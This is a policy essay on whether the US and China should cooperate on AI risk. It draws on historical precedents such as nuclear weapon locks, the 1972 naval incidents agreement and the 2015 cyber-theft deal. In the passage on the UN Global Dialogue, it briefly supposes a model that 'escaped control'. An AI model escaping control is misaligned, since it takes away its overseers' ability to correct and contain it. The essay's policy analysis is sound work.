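Experts who support the US-China talks disagree about whether the talks should aim for limits. Chris McGuire wants them to, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, prefers what he calls "parallel" discussions and actions. Each government would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and adopt what it found useful. Neither would act only because the other had promised to do the same.

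MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Sheehan. They think red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, after regular contact has restored some trust. They would begin with three problems: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure.

Parallel practice avoids the prisoner's dilemma because each side takes only the steps it would want to take regardless of what the other does. A Chinese bank is safer if Chinese developers test their models for hacking skills, whatever American developers do. This approach needs no inspectors and can continue when relations are bad. But it cannot produce restraint that either government would regret if the other cheated, such as slowing AI development.

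The main attraction of McGuire's approach is that it could produce such restraint. But it would depend on verification that neither government has today, and China would have to accept limits while it was behind. Sheehan's approach is better for the next few rounds of talks, but ruling out limits permanently would be a mistake, because the risks may grow faster than trust does.

Research on verification could begin under either approach, and the governments would not have to promise any restraint. Bucknall's group considers verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together. American and Chinese engineers could meet in a third country with a few ordinary chips. One team would try to hide a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles.

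## When rival governments have cooperated on dangerous technology

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an underground explosion at each, because their governments disagreed about how to check a treaty limit on the size of tests. The governments had signed the treaty in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on a method.

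Other cases show how much the circumstances matter. It helps to ask of each case whether both sides feared the same danger, whether each could check what the other did, whether cooperation gave the rival an advantage, whether leaders backed it, and whether it survived a crisis.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that no soldier or allied government could use one without permission. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. American officials saw that the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the principle in a public speech that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. American experts also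 raised the idea with Soviet counterparts.

The Americans shared the idea of putting locks on bombs but kept their designs secret. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and Soviet engineers could build one from their own parts. Washington could not check whether they did, but lost very little if they did not. The Soviet Union did develop locking devices. It is hard to say how much the American hints contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want tight control over their generals.

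Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this kind of help in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that it depends on the nature of the technology as well as on wanting a rival's weapons to be safer. Rivals can share a simple idea in conversation, but a complex safety system depends on know-how that engineers can share only by working together. They won't do that without some trust in each other.

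China's experience fits his argument. By the 1990s American locks were much more sophisticated and built deep into the warhead, so explaining them meant explaining part of the weapon. When Chinese experts asked for help, Washington refused. The two countries' weapons laboratories began a cautious exchange on safer subjects, such as guarding nuclear material, but it collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. That gap made it easy for American critics to see any exchange as a gift to China.

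Fear of nuclear terrorism later revived cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which dealt partly with protection against terrorists. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed the official work, although private experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Nuclear terrorism would be as dangerous now as in 2016, so the shared fear of it was not enough to keep the governments working together.

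### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and pilots flew threateningly near the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018) reports that the Soviet Union changed its mind after a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier Ark Royal that year.

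US and Soviet naval officers then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the incidents-at-sea agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical discussion kept away from political attention. The navies' chiefs signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit there.

Under the agreement, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other ship's bridge. The two navies report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The negotiators put aside what they could not settle, leaving out submarines at American insistence and setting no minimum distance between ships. Moscow wanted fixed distances and the US Navy opposed them, and the two sides were still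 arguing about it 45 years later, according to a 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article.

Compliance was easy to check because a captain could watch and photograph what the other ship did. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both governments had signed six weeks earlier, provided no inspectors, and a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

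The naval agreement had its hardest test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the US ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that postponing it might let Moscow claim the accord needed renegotiating. The delegation went but skipped the usual lavish outings (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Soviet visitors came to Washington the following year.

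Those meetings seem to have changed behaviour. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at a review, "those practices stopped", and that US Navy pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. A Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. After a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany, the United States postponed the 1985 review by six months but did not cancel it.

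The agreement was not the only reason incidents at sea fell in the 1970s, because relations between the two countries were also improving. Incidents increased again in the 1980s as relations worsened, though Lehman said in 1985 that they were still far less frequent than in the 1960s. The rules applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet warships rammed two American ships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and that, according to Air University, the agreement did not cover.

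### Similar rules, worse results

In 1998, the United States and China agreed to hold annual talks on maritime safety, modelled on the US-Soviet talks. A 2014 memorandum between them repeated some of the 1972 US-Soviet rules, including the ban on simulated attacks. Dangerous encounters continued. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Michael Green, a former US official, says of the 1990s agreement that "it didn't work".

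Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says the US and Chinese navies disagree about what they are trying to prevent. The Americans want their crews to be safe in waters they consider international, while China also wants foreign forces to stay away from its coast. American commanders believe Beijing orders some of the risky manoeuvres to make them leave. If so, better rules for avoiding accidents would not help much, because the danger is intended.

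Publicity now makes it harder to settle complaints. The American and Soviet navies kept theirs private, but today a video of a near miss reaches the public within hours, and an admiral whose pilot has just been praised at home is unlikely to admit a mistake. The US-China agreements also rank lower than the 1972 US-Soviet accord, which bound the two governments. They are between defence ministries, and China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan.

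Washington has also dropped channels for talks with Beijing. The Trump administration abandoned a high-level security dialogue in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the maritime talks stopped in 2022 and resumed in April 2024.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying on governments and armies. The US government said it already did not steal secrets for American companies, so the agreement required only China to give something up.

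China seems to have agreed mainly because of American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit journalists reported that Obama was preparing sanctions.

The best public evidence of what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports FireEye's monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

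Intrusions fell, but roughly half of the fall came before July 2015, two months before the agreement. FireEye gave more weight to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The agreement is hard to separate from that pressure, because Xi signed it under threat of sanctions. John Carlin, former head of the Justice Department's national security division, credited the combination of charges, sanctions and diplomacy. Other experts quoted by MIT Technology Review doubted that Washington deserved so much credit.

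The count has limits because FireEye saw mostly its own customers' networks, and hackers who became stealthier would have dropped out of its figures. The Cipher Brief adds that some hackers may have moved to other targets. Even a confirmed theft could be ambiguous, because stolen navigation software might help either a company or an air force. Still, Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, saw a role for security companies in checking such agreements. They can publish evidence without exposing a government's spies.

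Both governments took the follow-up seriously for a while. Fortune (2016) reported that China sent senior officials to a second round of talks in June 2016 even though the US homeland security secretary had withdrawn because of a mass shooting in Orlando.

By 2018 the restraint had weakened. In March the US Trade Representative concluded that China was conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Strategist objected that most of the thefts in the findings dated from before 2015. Better evidence came later that year, when Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" after the agreement but that China was by then "well beyond the bounds" of it, according to Firstpost. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had allegedly continued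 into 2018.

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows why the hacking increased. The trade war may have contributed, since Beijing had less to gain from avoiding sanctions once Washington was imposing tariffs anyway.

### The 1979 science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, a month after their countries opened diplomatic relations. It gave government agencies a legal framework for joint projects. In one of the best known, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 pregnancies in China in the 1990s and found that folic acid pills greatly reduced serious defects of the brain and spine.

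The two sides cooperated because both gained from it. Fear played little part, except in work on diseases such as influenza. Both sides could also see whether cooperation was happening, because the researchers shared samples and published results.

The agreement outlasted the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It came closest to ending in 2024, without a comparable crisis. By then China was a scientific rival, and Republicans in Congress argued that joint research was helping its military. The Biden administration twice extended the agreement by six months, then let it lapse on 27 August.

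On 13 December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement for five years, backdated to August, in a much narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which Washington considers to include AI. American negotiators also obtained stronger terms on researchers' safety and access to data. The renewal lets the two countries keep cooperating on subjects such as weather and disease, but their agencies would need a separate arrangement to study AI safety together.

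### AI summits, UN texts and the safety institutes

Governments have signed many texts on AI since 2023. The United States and China have both supported several of them, none of which is binding.

| Text or body | United States | China | What governments promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | To identify shared risks and study them together | An international scientific report and more summits |
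| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | To promote safe AI and narrow digital divides | National programmes |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | To help developing countries build AI skills | Chinese workshops and a training plan |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Left out | To share research and test methods | Joint testing exercises |
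| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Another summit |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Voluntary projects |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026 | Wary | Supportive | To discuss AI regularly at the UN | A first meeting in Geneva |

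The Bletchley Declaration came closest to stating a fear shared by China and the United States. Both signed it, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, and it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Specialists from both countries advised on the first edition of the scientific report that followed. But China did not join the agreement reached on the second day of the Bletchley summit, when a smaller group of governments and leading companies backed safety tests of new models.

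The two UN resolutions show that the rivals can easily support each other's texts when little is at stake. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Both leave out military AI. Neither requires governments to report what they have done, so it is difficult to tell which training programmes would have happened without them.

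American policy changed when Trump returned to office. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a statement that about 60 countries and organisations supported. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration with China and more than 80 other countries, while Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration was voluntary and very general.

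The General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue in August 2025, together with a scientific panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion, and governments don't have to negotiate commitments. The format suits China's preference for the UN, but a meeting open to every member is a poor place for two governments to discuss how a particular model escaped control.

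The network of AI safety institutes has done more technical work with far fewer members. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that it left out China. The institutes were comparing tests without the country whose models came closest to the American ones, but members could speak more freely about how they get a model to reveal dangerous skills. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, in line with the Trump administration's preference for talking about measurement and standards.

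### The cases compared

| Case | Shared fear? | Could each side check? | Did it transfer an advantage? | Did leaders back it? | Did it survive a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, 1960s | Yes | No | Hardly any | Yes, in Washington | Not tested |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | No | No | In public | Moscow broke it from the start |
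| US-China science, 1979 | Little | Mostly | More as China caught up | Yes, for four decades | Yes, but later narrowed |
| US-China maritime safety, 1998 and 2014 | Partly | Yes | No | On and off | No |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Little | Partly | No | Yes, at first | Apparently not |
| AI summit declarations, 2023–2026 | In general terms | Little to check | No | China more steadily than the US | The series continued without US support in 2025 |
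| UN AI resolutions and Global Dialogue, 2024–2026 | In general terms | Little to check | No | China more steadily than the US | Resolutions not tested; US now wary |
| AI safety institutes, 2024 | Among members | Not between the rivals | Avoided by leaving China out | Yes, at the launch | Not tested between the rivals |

The most common condition for cooperation was that it gave the rival little it could use. Washington shared the idea of a lock with Moscow but refused more advanced help to Beijing, and it kept the science agreement by excluding the technologies it worried about. The clearest failure on this point was the laboratory exchange, which dealt with protecting nuclear material but ended in 1999 because of suspicion that China was gaining weapons secrets.

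Shared fear mainly affected when governments cooperated. The Soviet Union ignored the American proposal for naval talks for more than two years, then accepted much the same proposal in a year of serious collisions. Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's Mythos model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote for DigiChina that Beijing first treated the model's abilities as American hype, then began to worry that Chinese networks would be exposed. But governments can also cooperate without a common fear. Joint science offered them benefits, and a threat led to the cyber agreement.

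Verification became important only when keeping a promise went against a government's interests. Nobody needed to inspect Soviet locks, because the Americans were no worse off if the Soviet Union did without them. The Biological Weapons Convention required Moscow to give up weapons it wanted, and without inspections Moscow kept them. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding (2026) advises American officials to doubt that guardrails will constrain China unless they can be verified or enforced. The biological weapons case supports this advice. The naval agreement is a partial exception. Nobody could enforce it, but each side could see violations and respond in kind.

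Presidents could make cooperation possible where officials could not. Nixon's summit gave the naval negotiators a deadline, and the sudden American change of position in Paris shows how quickly support can disappear with a new leader. People with a professional interest in the more durable arrangements, such as naval officers and health researchers, then took them over. Xi and Obama's nuclear security centre still has its experts but has lost its official work. Thorpe, writing for NTI, warns that any diplomatic event between Washington and Beijing can become a contest, even when its subject is unrelated to the dispute.

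Crises did the most damage when one government used contact with its rival as a bargaining tool, as Beijing did with the maritime talks in 2022. The Pentagon nearly did the same in 1980, but decided that bad relations made the meeting more necessary.

### How far these cases can support a rule

The pattern in the table supports only limited conclusions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has nine rows, several of which overlap. Only the naval agreement has a clearly favourable answer to every question, so the pattern depends heavily on a single success.

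The cases are also the ones that people remember. Officials must have drafted many offers that they never sent or that the other side ignored, and those leave few records. If shared fear was just as common in those cases, it explains much less than it seems to. Some answers in the table are also matters of judgement. A historian who thought Chinese commanders feared collisions as much as American ones did would blame weak political backing for the failure of the maritime talks. The failures usually lacked more than one condition, so it is hard to say which absence was decisive.

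AI differs from all the older cases in ways that could make cooperation harder. Private companies build the most capable models, whereas governments control their navies. Governments also can't observe what a distant data centre is computing the way a captain can see another ship. Washington and Moscow had roughly comparable arsenals by 1972, but the United States leads China in AI, so any exchange would look more like a transfer to China.

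A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The American and Soviet navies agreed on rules even though they did not trust each other and their governments were arming opposite sides in Vietnam during the negotiations. Trust therefore cannot be a precondition for every kind of cooperation. Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention show that a shared promise about a terrible weapon may not hold, even when breaking it would be reckless.
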